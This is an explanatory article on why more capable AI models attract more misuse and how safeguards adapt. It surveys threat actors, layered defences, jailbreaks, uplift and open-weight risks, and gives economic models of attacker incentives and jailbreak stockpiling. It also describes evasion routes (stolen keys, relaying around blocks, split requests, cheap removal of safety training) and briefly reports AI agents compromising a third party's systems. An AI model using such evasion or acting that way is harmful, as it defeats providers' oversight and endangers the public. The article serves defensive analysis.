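# Why more capable AI models attract more misuse attempts, and how providers expect to adapt their safeguards

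## What is misuse of a frontier model, and what stands in its way?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, and misuse is a person deliberately using one to cause harm. These models write software, summarise scientific papers, converse in many languages and increasingly carry out long tasks with little supervision. The same abilities can help people commit fraud, conduct espionage and plan attacks. Most people use the models through an online service, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Safeguards are everything the providers do to prevent misuse, including training a model to refuse, filtering requests, looking for patterns of abuse, banning accounts and restricting access.

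*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who has the bad intent. Misuse occurs when a user instructs an AI system to do something harmful against the developer's wishes, whereas in misalignment the system itself is the adversary and takes actions its developer did not intend. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on preparing a model with advanced hacking skills for release, makes the same distinction. It also refers to a case of misalignment, the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents running a test of hacking ability compromised a third party's systems with no malicious user involved.

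Aligning a model with its user's wishes does not by itself prevent misuse, because the model will do what a criminal wants too unless something else prevents it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) go further in *Misalignment or misuse?* and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse.

### Who misuses models, and what they want

A threat actor is any person or group that tries to misuse a model, from a lone fraudster to a state agency. State agencies mostly want information. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity between December 2025 and August 2026, describes a Russian-speaking espionage operation against Ukrainian and European governments and makers of military drones. The operators wanted access to mailboxes, passwords and drone designs, and used Claude to build and run their hacking tools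 faster.

Organised criminals misuse frontier models to make money. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment to return it or stay silent, used Claude to work through their victims' networks and extract customer records. Other criminals use models for much simpler tasks. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes fraud networks, probably based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to write scam scripts, impersonate people, translate messages and keep victims engaged.

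A model can partly make up for the staff and specialist knowledge that a state agency has and a lone individual lacks. Anthropic reports that in spring 2026 a single French-speaking activist used Claude against European political parties, media and think-tanks, and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. Developers have designed many of their biological safeguards with another such individual in mind, the would-be terrorist with no scientific training.

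Commercial rivals can copy a model's abilities through illicit distillation, in which they collect the model's outputs in breach of its terms and train their own model on them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that this gives rivals powerful capabilities for a fraction of the time and cost of developing them independently. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million illicit distillation exchanges between May and July 2026 to the Chinese company Alibaba. Rivals who distill a model may not want to attack anyone, but the copy poses a risk because it does not inherit the original's safeguards.

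Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and new, so they illustrate the range of threat actors but provide little evidence of how common each kind is.

### One request, layer by layer

A hosted model runs on computers that the provider controls. Users send requests and receive answers over the internet, so the provider can place a check at each stage. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes the strategy as defence-in-depth, in which developers combine several safeguards so that the failure of any one matters less.

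In its September report, Anthropic describes a request from May 2026 that shows how the layers work. Someone asked Claude for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain. The proposed experiments would have made the virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute.

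**Account checks** come first. A provider can verify a customer's identity, look for signs of mass-produced accounts and refuse service to certain countries. These checks don't show what the customer will ask. They also fail when the account holder and the real user are different people. Anthropic traced the chikungunya request to a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform routed its traffic through US servers to get around the block. Other threat actors steal API keys, the credentials that let software use a model at a customer's expense. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from their legitimate owners.

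**The model's trained refusal** is the next obstacle. Developers show the model examples of requests it should decline and reward the responses that human or AI graders prefer. Whether the model refuses depends on the text it receives, which does not always reveal harm. A China-based studio used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people on dating apps, who talked to at least 25,000 users in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model identified harm in its written reasoning but stayed in character. According to a report on safeguards by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, this training changes a model's surface behaviour but leaves the underlying capability intact.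 A user who rewords a request or breaks it into steps may still obtain an answer. Training a model to refuse more readily also makes it turn away people with legitimate medical questions.

**Classifiers** are separate AI systems that run alongside the model and check requests, outputs or the model's internal activity for signs of misuse. Some can stop an answer while the model is still producing it. Anthropic's biological classifier blocked every exchange associated with the chikungunya request. But a classifier that examines one exchange at a time can miss a project that someone has divided into innocent-looking pieces or spread over several accounts. A classifier also protects only the traffic the provider runs it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap of this kind, disclosed by Anthropic itself, that lasted from May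 2025 to April 2026.

**Offline monitoring** is the review of past activity across conversations and accounts. It can take longer than a check that keeps a user waiting, and can draw on far more context. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes one method, in which software summarises each interaction and then analyses the summaries together. This can expose an automated propaganda campaign whose individual messages look harmless. In the chikungunya case, the investigation after the block uncovered the platform behind the request.

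Monitoring also has gaps. The platform used a zero-data-retention service, which does not keep the content of exchanges for later review. It also sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse, and Anthropic could not see those requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly reports that threat actors may use different models at different points in an operation, alongside ordinary websites and social media accounts, so each company holds only part of the evidence.

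**A ban, or a report to the authorities,** comes last. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, investigators establish what happened, identify the people responsible where the evidence allows, close the accounts, share the findings with governments when relevant and use them to improve the safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts linked to the chikungunya platform, worked with partners to take down its relay networks and informed other AI companies and government authorities. The operator regained access within days and within weeks was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. A ban's lasting value depends on how hard it is to get another account and on what the provider has learned from the last one.

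### Getting past the layers, and what it is worth

A jailbreak is any technique that gets a model to do harmful work its safeguards are meant to prevent. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford describes an early one from the time of GPT-4, which presented a request for dangerous information as a scene in a play.

A universal jailbreak is a single method that works across many different harmful requests. In its reward program for outside hackers, Anthropic gives them eight harmful biology questions that its classifiers should block. A method that gets one question answered is a jailbreak, and one that gets all eight answered is at least close to universal. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says it worries most about universal jailbreaks because it expects a non-expert building a biological weapon to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. A jailbreak that works only once, or that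 makes the answers worse, would therefore be of limited use. Anthropic says it is unsure of this, since someone might get a full plan in one session. It also notes in the report that widely known universal jailbreaks defeat the trained refusals of most current models when no classifier protects the models.

Uplift is how much more a threat actor can do with the model than with the other tools available. Anthropic measured it in a trial in which participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Participants with internet access but no Claude model scored 25% on the graders' scale, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63%, which Anthropic reports as an uplift of 2.53 times. The weaker Claude Sonnet 4 gave an uplift of 1.70 times. All participants still made critical errors, and a higher score on a written plan doesn't show that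 someone could produce a working weapon. A model also provides little uplift if an equally good one is already freely available.

Something is dual use if it has both legitimate and harmful uses. Botulinum toxin is a standard example. Several nations pursued it as a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses to treat migraine. Dual use limits what any filter can achieve, because the same question may come from a vaccine researcher or a weapons programme. Even the person asking may not know which purpose their work serves. Anthropic cites the Soviet programme Biopreparat, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive science. In two of the company's 2026 cases, researchers redesigned toxins and venom molecules with Claude's help, largely unimpeded, because the classifier was meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concluded that the only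 safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through trusted access, which gives vetted users what the provider blocks for everyone else.

Scaffolding is the code and tools built around a model that let it carry out many steps by itself. The Russian-speaking espionage group had scaffolding that checked whether security products were detecting its malicious software. When they were, AI agents modified and rebuilt the software until the products no longer detected it. A model's practical usefulness to a threat actor therefore depends partly on the scaffolding around it, and anyone can now download ready-made frameworks for attacking networks.

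### What a downloaded model leaves behind

All five layers depend on the provider standing between the user and the model. The developer of an open-weight model gives up that position by publishing the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model privately, without an account check. Users can leave out the classifiers, which are separate programs. Clifford notes that when a developer packages filters with the model, changing a few lines of code often disables them. The developer receives no record of the conversations, so it has nothing to review and no account to close.

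A model's trained refusals remain after it is downloaded because they are part of its weights, but further training can remove them. Clifford cites a study in which researchers removed the safety training from several of Meta's Llama models for less than $200. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a few dozen harmful examples are sometimes enough. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never develops the ability. However, a user may be able to restore the missing knowledge through further training or by including it in the request.

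The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, adds that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release. It also credits these models with significant benefits for research and commerce, particularly for people and organisations with few resources. A company can still host an open-weight model with its own checks, but running the model privately removes them. A late 2025 update to the previous edition estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. On that estimate, an ability that a provider guards closely today may be available without safeguards fairly soon.

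### The claim

Developers argue that the more a model can do, the more a threat actor stands to gain by misusing it, so more people will try and they will try harder. They conclude that safeguards must improve just to keep risk constant. Many providers already work on this assumption by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a company's own rules require stronger safeguards.

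Expected harm from misuse is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed, multiplied by the average harm of a success. If a new model doubles both the number of attempts and the harm of each success, the share that succeed must fall to a quarter of its former level for expected harm to stay the same.

Either part can be true without the other, however. If the number of attempts stays the same but each success does twice the damage, the provider still has to halve the success rate to keep total harm from rising. If attempts rise but the newcomers are mostly unskilled people whom existing safeguards stop easily, the share of attempts that succeed will fall without any improvement in the safeguards. The number of attempts therefore matters less than who is making them and how much each could achieve.

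## Why would a more capable model attract more attempts at misuse?

Someone who wants to defraud strangers or break into a company can misuse a frontier model, use another tool or spend their time on something else. The argument that capability attracts misuse assumes that people make this choice at least partly by comparing costs and gains. As a decision rule, an attempt pays when

p × G − b − d > 0

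The chance of success is p. The gain, G, is how much more a success is worth than the attacker's best alternative, such as doing the job by hand or with a different model. G is net of the ordinary expense of running the model. The burden of getting past the safeguards, b, includes the time spent finding a jailbreak and the price of replacement accounts. The expected penalty, d, is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the severity of the consequences, such as a closed account or a prison sentence.

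This is a simplification from the economics of crime, whose classic source is Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker assumes that a person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from any other use of the same time and resources. On this view, criminals can have the same basic motives as other people and differ only in what they stand to gain or lose. Becker counts psychological rewards as well as money, so G can include status or revenge.

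The rule leaves out attitudes to risk. Judges have long believed that the likelihood of conviction deters offenders more than the severity of the sentence. In Becker's model, that pattern implies that offenders enjoy risk. A person who enjoys risk might go ahead even when the rule predicts a small loss.

### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented.

| Situation | p | G | b | d | Average result |
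|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.5 | $1,000 | $600 | $100 | −$200 |
| New model with better safeguards | 0.2 | $10,000 | $1,000 | $300 | +$700 |
| New model after a free one appears | 0.2 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $300 | −$1,100 |

With the old model, half of all attempts succeed, but success is worth so little that the average attempt loses $200. Success with the new model is worth ten times as much to the attacker. The provider has also improved every safeguard, so attempts succeed less often, cost more and carry a higher expected penalty, but the average attempt still earns $700. To make attempts unprofitable again, the provider must reduce the chance of success below 0.13 or raise the cost of getting past the safeguards above $1,700.

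By the same rule, an attempt is profitable when p is greater than (b + d) ÷ G. That threshold is 0.7 for the old model and 0.13 for the new one, so an attacker using the new model can fail 86 times in 100 and still come out ahead. The result depends on how much the gain grows. If the new model had only doubled G to $2,000, the attacker would have lost $900 on average under the same safeguards.

Suppose someone then releases a free model that supplies $9,000 of the $10,000 benefit. The guarded model's advantage over the best alternative shrinks to $1,000, and an attempt to misuse it loses the attacker $1,100. The attacker uses the free model instead, so attempts against one provider can fall without any reduction in harm.

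For hacking, a free open-weight substitute may arrive sooner than the general lag of just under a year suggests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the British government, put the lag in hacking at six to ten months in 2025, and found a shorter lag in later tests covering advances up to February 2026. AISI cautions that this result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that followed.

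The example also assigns the whole $1,000 cost of defeating the safeguards to one attempt, but a universal jailbreak can be reused. If it works ten times, the cost falls to $100 per attempt and the average profit rises to $1,600. If the provider detects and blocks it after one use, the attacker has spent the full $1,000 on a single attempt. This is why *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which puts a dollar figure on b, estimates what an attacker would spend before finding a reusable method.

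Most of these quantities are uncertain for real attackers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) includes a comparable model of uplift, which it describes as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It argues that an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none, provided that people treat conclusions that depend on its details with caution. The same applies to the rule here, which is useful for working out whether a change encourages or discourages an attacker, but is poor at predicting how many attacks will follow. Attempts rise only to the extent that the change makes an attack worthwhile for people who were already close to breaking even.

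### What can make an attempt unprofitable

Anderljung and Hazell's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* divides the possible responses into three kinds, and each affects a different part of the rule. Restrictions on what a model will do, or on who can use it, raise b and lower p. Measures that limit the damage after misuse reduce the attacker's gain, for example when a social media company finds deepfakes and stops them from spreading. Legal punishment raises d.

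Anderljung and Hazell prefer to limit damage or punish offenders where that is enough, because restricting a model also hinders legitimate users. They expect restrictions to become more necessary as the possible harms grow. Becker similarly argues that deterring crime has costs, which past some point can outweigh the benefit. A provider that could get p below 0.13 only by refusing many honest customers might reasonably decide against it.

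Penalties also do little to deter many of the people who misuse frontier models. The operator behind the chikungunya request returned within days of losing its accounts. A government hacker working from their own country has little reason to fear a foreign court. For attackers like these, d is small, so preventing misuse depends mostly on the safeguards.

### More effort, more experts and more novices

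"More attempts" covers three different effects. They can occur separately, and they have different consequences for the harm that results.

**Existing attackers spend more on each attempt.** The most an attacker should be willing to pay to get past the safeguards is p × G − d. In the worked example, this rises from $400 for the old model to $1,700 for the new one. A fraudster who used to give up after an afternoon now has reason to keep going for a week or to buy a jailbreak. A count of attackers would not reflect this extra effort. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* calls more capable models "juicier targets" and suggests that attackers will grow more confident that jailbreaks are worth acquiring. They might stockpile jailbreaks and save some for later models, much as hacking groups stockpile unpatched software flaws.

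Cheaper labour can also make new kinds of attack profitable. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) points out that human hackers have concentrated on widely used software, because they need many potential victims to recover the cost of finding a difficult flaw. A language model can look for thousands of easy flaws in products with only a few thousand users each. It can also tailor an attack to each victim, where a human would use the same one on everybody. Carlini and colleagues found that some of these attacks were still too expensive to use widely in 2025, but expected the incentive to grow as models became cheaper.

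**Skilled groups attempt misuse once models are useful to them.** Because G is the gain over the best alternative, a group with its own experts gets little from a weak model. Suppose a team makes $50,000 per operation without AI. It has no reason to use a model that could help a beginner earn $1,000, but a model that raises its takings to $60,000 is worth $10,000 per operation. The team is also likely to face a lower b than a beginner, because experience in security and in building scaffolding helps with making jailbreaks.

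The essay says there are probably many competent attackers who stay away from jailbreaking because models are still too weak for their purposes, but it doesn't estimate how many. Existing safeguards may never have faced such attackers. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, Xander Davies likewise expected more capable systems to bring both stronger defences and much more sophisticated attackers. A provider could see attempts become much more skilled even if their number rises only slightly.

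**A more capable model attracts unskilled people because misuse requires less skill.** A beginner's chance of success used to be close to zero, even when the model answered every question, because the beginner could not carry out the rest of the job. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think-tank CSIS, cites a study in which people without expertise tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. For example, if a tenth of the internet group had succeeded, about a third of the model group would have.

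Novices add little harm when existing safeguards easily stop them, but that changes if a model can carry out the attack by itself. A novice who gets past the safeguards once may then have an expert's abilities for as long as the access lasts.

### How much cheaper a stronger model makes an attack

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) gives the clearest measurement of how capability changes attack costs. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. It imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberately planted way in.

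Each model started on a machine that could reach the network but had no login details for it. AISI told the model to gain administrative control of the company's research systems and gave no further guidance. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range had taken five months to build, and AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected it to remain unbeaten for much longer.

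GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in model usage, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. One step in capability raised the success rate from zero to 100% of completed runs, and the next cut the median cost by about 60%. Only in April, AISI had reported the first success on an earlier range, a small, weakly defended network that Claude Mythos Preview fully compromised in three of ten attempts.

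The $168 is a running cost, so the decision rule subtracts it from G. It gives no information about b, because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The accompanying paper, AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), states that the results do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards engaged, as they are for the public. A criminal would also have to choose a victim, gain initial access and turn whatever they stole into money.

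Several other conditions made the task easier than a real attack. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the fullest list:

- The network ran automated protection software, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows security features, including one that protects stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation.
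- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pose as machines inside the network, so they could skip the outer layer of defences.
- The goal was a narrow one.

The network was also small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations now rely on cloud services. However, AISI noted that better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

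An attacker can afford many failures if each attempt costs little. If live defenders cut the success rate to one in ten, a successful attack would still cost only about $1,680 in model usage. That figure leaves out any other consequences of failure. A failed attempt can alert the defenders, who may fix the vulnerability before the next one, so ten attempts on one watched network are worth less to an attacker than one attempt on each of ten networks.

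The improvement is less even in tests on real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate rose from 14% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% with GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier.

These rates also show how greater capability offsets safeguards. An attacker's overall chance of success, p, is the chance that the safeguards let the work through multiplied by the chance that the work then succeeds. On the medium challenges, the chance that the work succeeds doubled, so the safeguards would have to let through half as much as before to keep p the same, even without any growth in G.

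### When the remaining obstacle is something a model cannot supply

A model can be very good at one part of a crime while another part stays as hard as ever. CSIS explains this with ladders and gates. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes possible for a particular person or group. The ladder is everything they can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials, facilities and staff. AI adds some rungs, but whether anyone reaches the gate depends on which rungs are still missing.

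Suppose a model raises someone's chance of producing a workable plan from 20% to 80%, but they have only a 1% chance of obtaining the materials. Their overall chance of success, p, quadruples from 0.2% to 0.8% but is still tiny, so a person who understood the odds would have little more reason to try than before.

In biology, CSIS cites the result on written protocols alongside a trial in which 153 participants did the laboratory work. AI had no significant effect on whether they completed a multi-stage task. This is direct evidence that the remaining obstacles matter, though the participants used models from mid-2025, and a trial of that size could miss a modest effect. More recently, researchers used AI to design thousands of genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They synthesised and tested nearly 300 and recovered 16 working viruses. The work took expert researchers, specially trained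 models and extensive laboratory screening, so a novice could not have done it.

Nuclear weapons are further out of reach because no model can provide enriched uranium or the plant to make it. A model can write any number of propaganda posts, but they will have political influence only if people see them and trust whoever is posting.

The remaining obstacles are most effective against people who have nothing but the model. A state with a civilian nuclear industry, or a scientist with a laboratory, has already overcome many of them, and the model may remove the last one. CSIS cites research suggesting that AI could help such states with procurement, so some of the obstacles outside the model may also become easier to overcome.

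Hacking has fewer physical obstacles, but finding a flaw is only part of the work. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* (2026) notes that brokers pay millions of dollars for a complete, reliable method of breaking into a modern phone or browser. It argues that the price of such a method will not fall to the cost of running a model, because many of the candidate flaws a model produces are worthless to an attacker.

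### When gains level off

Extra capability helps an attacker only if the task requires it. Once a model can write a convincing scam message in fluent Spanish, the ability to prove theorems adds little for a scammer. If the newer model also has stronger safeguards, b rises while G stays the same, so the attacker does better with the older model.

The calculations in *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* assume that the value of misuse grows by the same amount each time capability doubles. The essay acknowledges that value may instead level off in some fields and accelerate in others. It seems to be levelling off for fraud that depends on simple text, but not yet for hacking, since the top tier of Irregular's challenges remains unsolved and each advance has opened up targets that earlier models could not attack.

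### When attackers act from ideology or habit

Terrorists and loyal intelligence officers may weigh the pros and cons of what they do, even if they seem too committed to. Ehrlich, an economist of crime, accepts that not every offender does this, but argues that even people who deliberately commit terrible crimes can make self-serving choices. A terrorist who doesn't care about money still has reason to prefer a method that works.

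Commitment does change what the rule predicts. Someone with an overwhelming motive may have been willing to try with the old model, or with no model. A better model would make them more likely to succeed rather than turn them into an attacker, so harm could rise with no increase in attempts. The NCSC takes a similar view of hacking in its annual review for 2026. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), it judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile groups want but highly likely to make them faster and more efficient.

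Habit is a bigger problem for the argument, because someone who sticks with familiar tools does not respond to a better model, at least until a colleague or competitor does well with it. Attackers also act on what they believe a model can do, so they may overlook a capability for months, or read about a striking test result and try something that the public version cannot do.

### When defenders gain more from the same capability

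A model that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner. If the owner fixes it first, the chance of success falls for every attacker, including those who use an open-weight model with no safeguards and whom a single provider's filters cannot reach. CSIS reports that AI systems in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches.

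For much of 2026, the visible effects of AI on software security were largely defensive. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that maintainers of the widely used Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploited such flaws.

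However, a fix protects nobody until someone installs it. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics* predicts that AI will move the bottleneck to defenders, who must work out which reports are real, review the patches and release them safely. In September, the NCSC's Dave Chismon argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, and that AI-enabled attacks would probably increase as a result (Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026).

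Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes an NCSC warning that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly between September and late November. The agency attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to ready-made hacking frameworks, combined with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. It added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that their tools gave them no new capability.

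This fits the decision rule, since cheaper attacks should lead to more attacks. It is weaker evidence for the developers' claim that each new frontier model attracts more misuse, because much of the saving came from tools that were cheap and easy to get. Stronger safeguards on the newest models would not have affected attacks that ran on open models. Stopping the resellers would have required better checks on who was using the providers' accounts.

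## Do attackers hold back their best methods until stronger models arrive?

An attacker with a working jailbreak can also wait for a stronger model, an option the cost-and-gain rule leaves out. A later model will be worth more to misuse, but the jailbreak may have stopped working by then. The essay *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* offers a simple model of this choice. Burning a jailbreak means using it, which gives the provider a chance to find and fix the weakness. If attackers are still holding back their best methods, today's safeguards look stronger than they are.

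### When waiting pays

Suppose the attacker waits Δ months. The jailbreak's half-life, h, is the number of months after which it has an even chance of still working, so the probability that it still works after the wait is 2^(−Δ/h). It may fail because the provider improves its classifiers, because someone else finds and reports it, or because the next model is not vulnerable to it.

The essay assumes that the value of a surviving jailbreak grows by the same amount every τ months, where τ is the time in which model capability doubles. A jailbreak that would earn $100 today would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two, so waiting multiplies its value by 1 + Δ/τ. If using the jailbreak now is worth 1, the expected value of waiting is

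U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ)

The best delay is the one that makes U largest. The natural logarithm of U peaks at the same point and is easier to work with:

ln U = ln(1 + Δ/τ) − Δ × (ln 2)/h

Its slope, found by differentiating with respect to Δ, is

1/(τ + Δ) − (ln 2)/h

The first term is the monthly growth in the jailbreak's value, as a proportion of what it is already worth. The second is the monthly risk of losing it. Proportional growth slows over time while the risk stays constant, so the attacker should wait until the two are equal, which happens when τ + Δ = h/ln 2. If the risk is the larger from the start, the attacker should act at once. The best delay is therefore

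Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ)

Since h/ln 2 is the jailbreak's average lifetime, the attacker should wait for that lifetime minus one doubling time.

The essay sets τ at about 4.3 months, its figure for the doubling time of the "time horizon", which is the research organisation METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. With this τ, the formula gives the following results.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works | Expected value (using it now = 1) |
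|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | none | 100% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

Waiting never raises the attacker's expected return if the half-life is below about three months. With a half-life of a year, waiting 13 months nearly doubles the expected return, but the attacker is slightly more likely than not to end up with nothing. A risk-averse attacker would act sooner and give up little expected return, because waiting only six months already raises it to 1.7.

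### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The formula assumes that a stronger AI model is still stronger after a jailbreak, and *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) supports this. It is less clear how much the extra strength is worth to an attacker. If the value of misuse doubles whenever capability doubles, the expected value becomes 2^(Δ/τ − Δ/h), which has no peak. The attacker should then wait indefinitely if h is longer than τ and act now if it is shorter. In practice, something outside the formula, such as a deadline or a shortage of money, would end the wait.

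If value levels off instead, the best wait is short. Suppose a scam can earn at most twice what it earns today. An attacker whose jailbreak has a half-life of a year should wait only the 4.3 months it takes for that value to double.

Impatience and rivals also shorten the wait. Suppose the provider's own repairs would give a jailbreak a half-life of 12 months, and there is an equal risk that a rival will expose it. The combined half-life is six months, and the best delay falls from 13 months to about four. If the attacker also values money a year from now half as much as money today, the best delay falls to six weeks and the gain from waiting falls to 4%. Two attackers who know they hold the same method should both act immediately, because each wants to strike just before the other and can work out that the other is thinking the same way.

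A steady half-life also describes retraining poorly, because a new model can break old methods all at once. Suppose each new model doubles capability, which adds one unit to a jailbreak's value, and the jailbreak has a fixed chance of carrying over. Waiting for the next model is worthwhile if that chance is above a half, since the value rises from one unit to two. Waiting for the model after that requires a chance above two-thirds, since the value rises only from two units to three. An attacker who puts the chance at 60% should therefore wait one generation and then act.

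Another assumption in the model is that each jailbreak can be used only once. If a discreet use today leaves at least an even chance that the method will still work, an attacker with a 12-month half-life does better to use it both now and later. A saved jailbreak is also worth no more than the time and resources needed to replace it. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time needed to break some models had risen from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months, though testers still broke every model. An attacker who can make a new jailbreak in a day has little reason to save an old one. If jailbreaks keep taking longer to make, attackers will have more reason to save the ones they have.

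The cost of replacing a method also differs between providers. When the research organisation FAR.AI tested four frontier models in July 2026, it broke the safeguards of two for under $300 each but did not break those of the other two, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). Attackers have more reason to save a method that works against the other two.

### How long jailbreaks last

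Nobody has measured how long secret jailbreaks keep working. Researchers can track only public jailbreaks, which providers can also read, and most of the records that include dates cover models that are now years old.

*Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreak prompts on three versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, from March, June and November 2023. On the November version, about 71% of the prompts succeeded less than a tenth of the time, including some that had worked best before. If all the prompts had worked in March, their half-life would be between four and five months, and under the formula an attacker would do best to wait about two months, for a gain of less than 10%. The true half-life may have been longer, since some prompts may never have worked well.

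The November model refused even to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the failed prompts. This suggests that OpenAI had taught the system to recognise the prompts themselves, in which case a secret prompt with different wording might have kept working. Three prompts from smaller online communities still worked more than 80% of the time.

Some attack methods keep working after particular prompts stop working. *JailbreakRadar* (2024) retested a range of attacks every two weeks and found that nearly all of them became less effective against GPT-3.5 after an update in mid-February. Results for three automated methods, which generate new prompts instead of repeating a fixed one, remained fairly stable across the updates. Results against GPT-4 changed less.

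More recent evidence suggests that some techniques still carry over between models. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with FAR.AI's chief executive Adam Gleave, covers kinds of attack that still work after several years, although they now transfer less readily from one model to another. CyberScoop's *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (2026) describes jailbreaks that researchers found on small open-weight models and that worked directly on frontier systems. An attacker can develop such a method without showing it to the provider, but rivals can search the same open models and may find it too.

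The general technique may therefore work for years, with any one version lasting months. An attacker who has saved only a particular prompt probably has reason to use it soon.

### Is anyone actually waiting?

There is no public evidence that any attacker has saved a jailbreak for a more capable model. The essay describes it as "reasonably likely" that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but gives no example. A successful stockpile would be secret, so the lack of examples is weak evidence either way.

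The jailbreakers who can be observed do not wait to attack new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, and about a week later *The state of the art in AI model jailbreaks* (Wilson, 2026) reported that people had already got around some of their restrictions. Pliny, a well-known jailbreaker, often breaks a new model within hours of its launch, according to the newsletter Control Plane. People like Pliny publish their results and gain from being first, so their behaviour is a poor guide to how a spy agency would act. A break within hours also suggests that the jailbreaker already had methods that had worked before, and an attacker who had been saving methods for a new model would look much the same from outside.

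Some violent groups are not waiting for stronger models either. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Cambridge researchers found that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram had used language models to develop and troubleshoot explosives, and had trained its cells to jailbreak them. Teaching a jailbreak method to many people makes it more likely to leak, which a group saving the method for later would want to avoid.

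*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were not much more complex than ordinary conversations, and that their complexity had stayed stable over time. It interpreted this as a sign that human ingenuity limits how sophisticated attacks can become. The same pattern would appear if skilled attackers were holding back their best methods, or if simple methods still worked. The data cover only attacks that people chose to make, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

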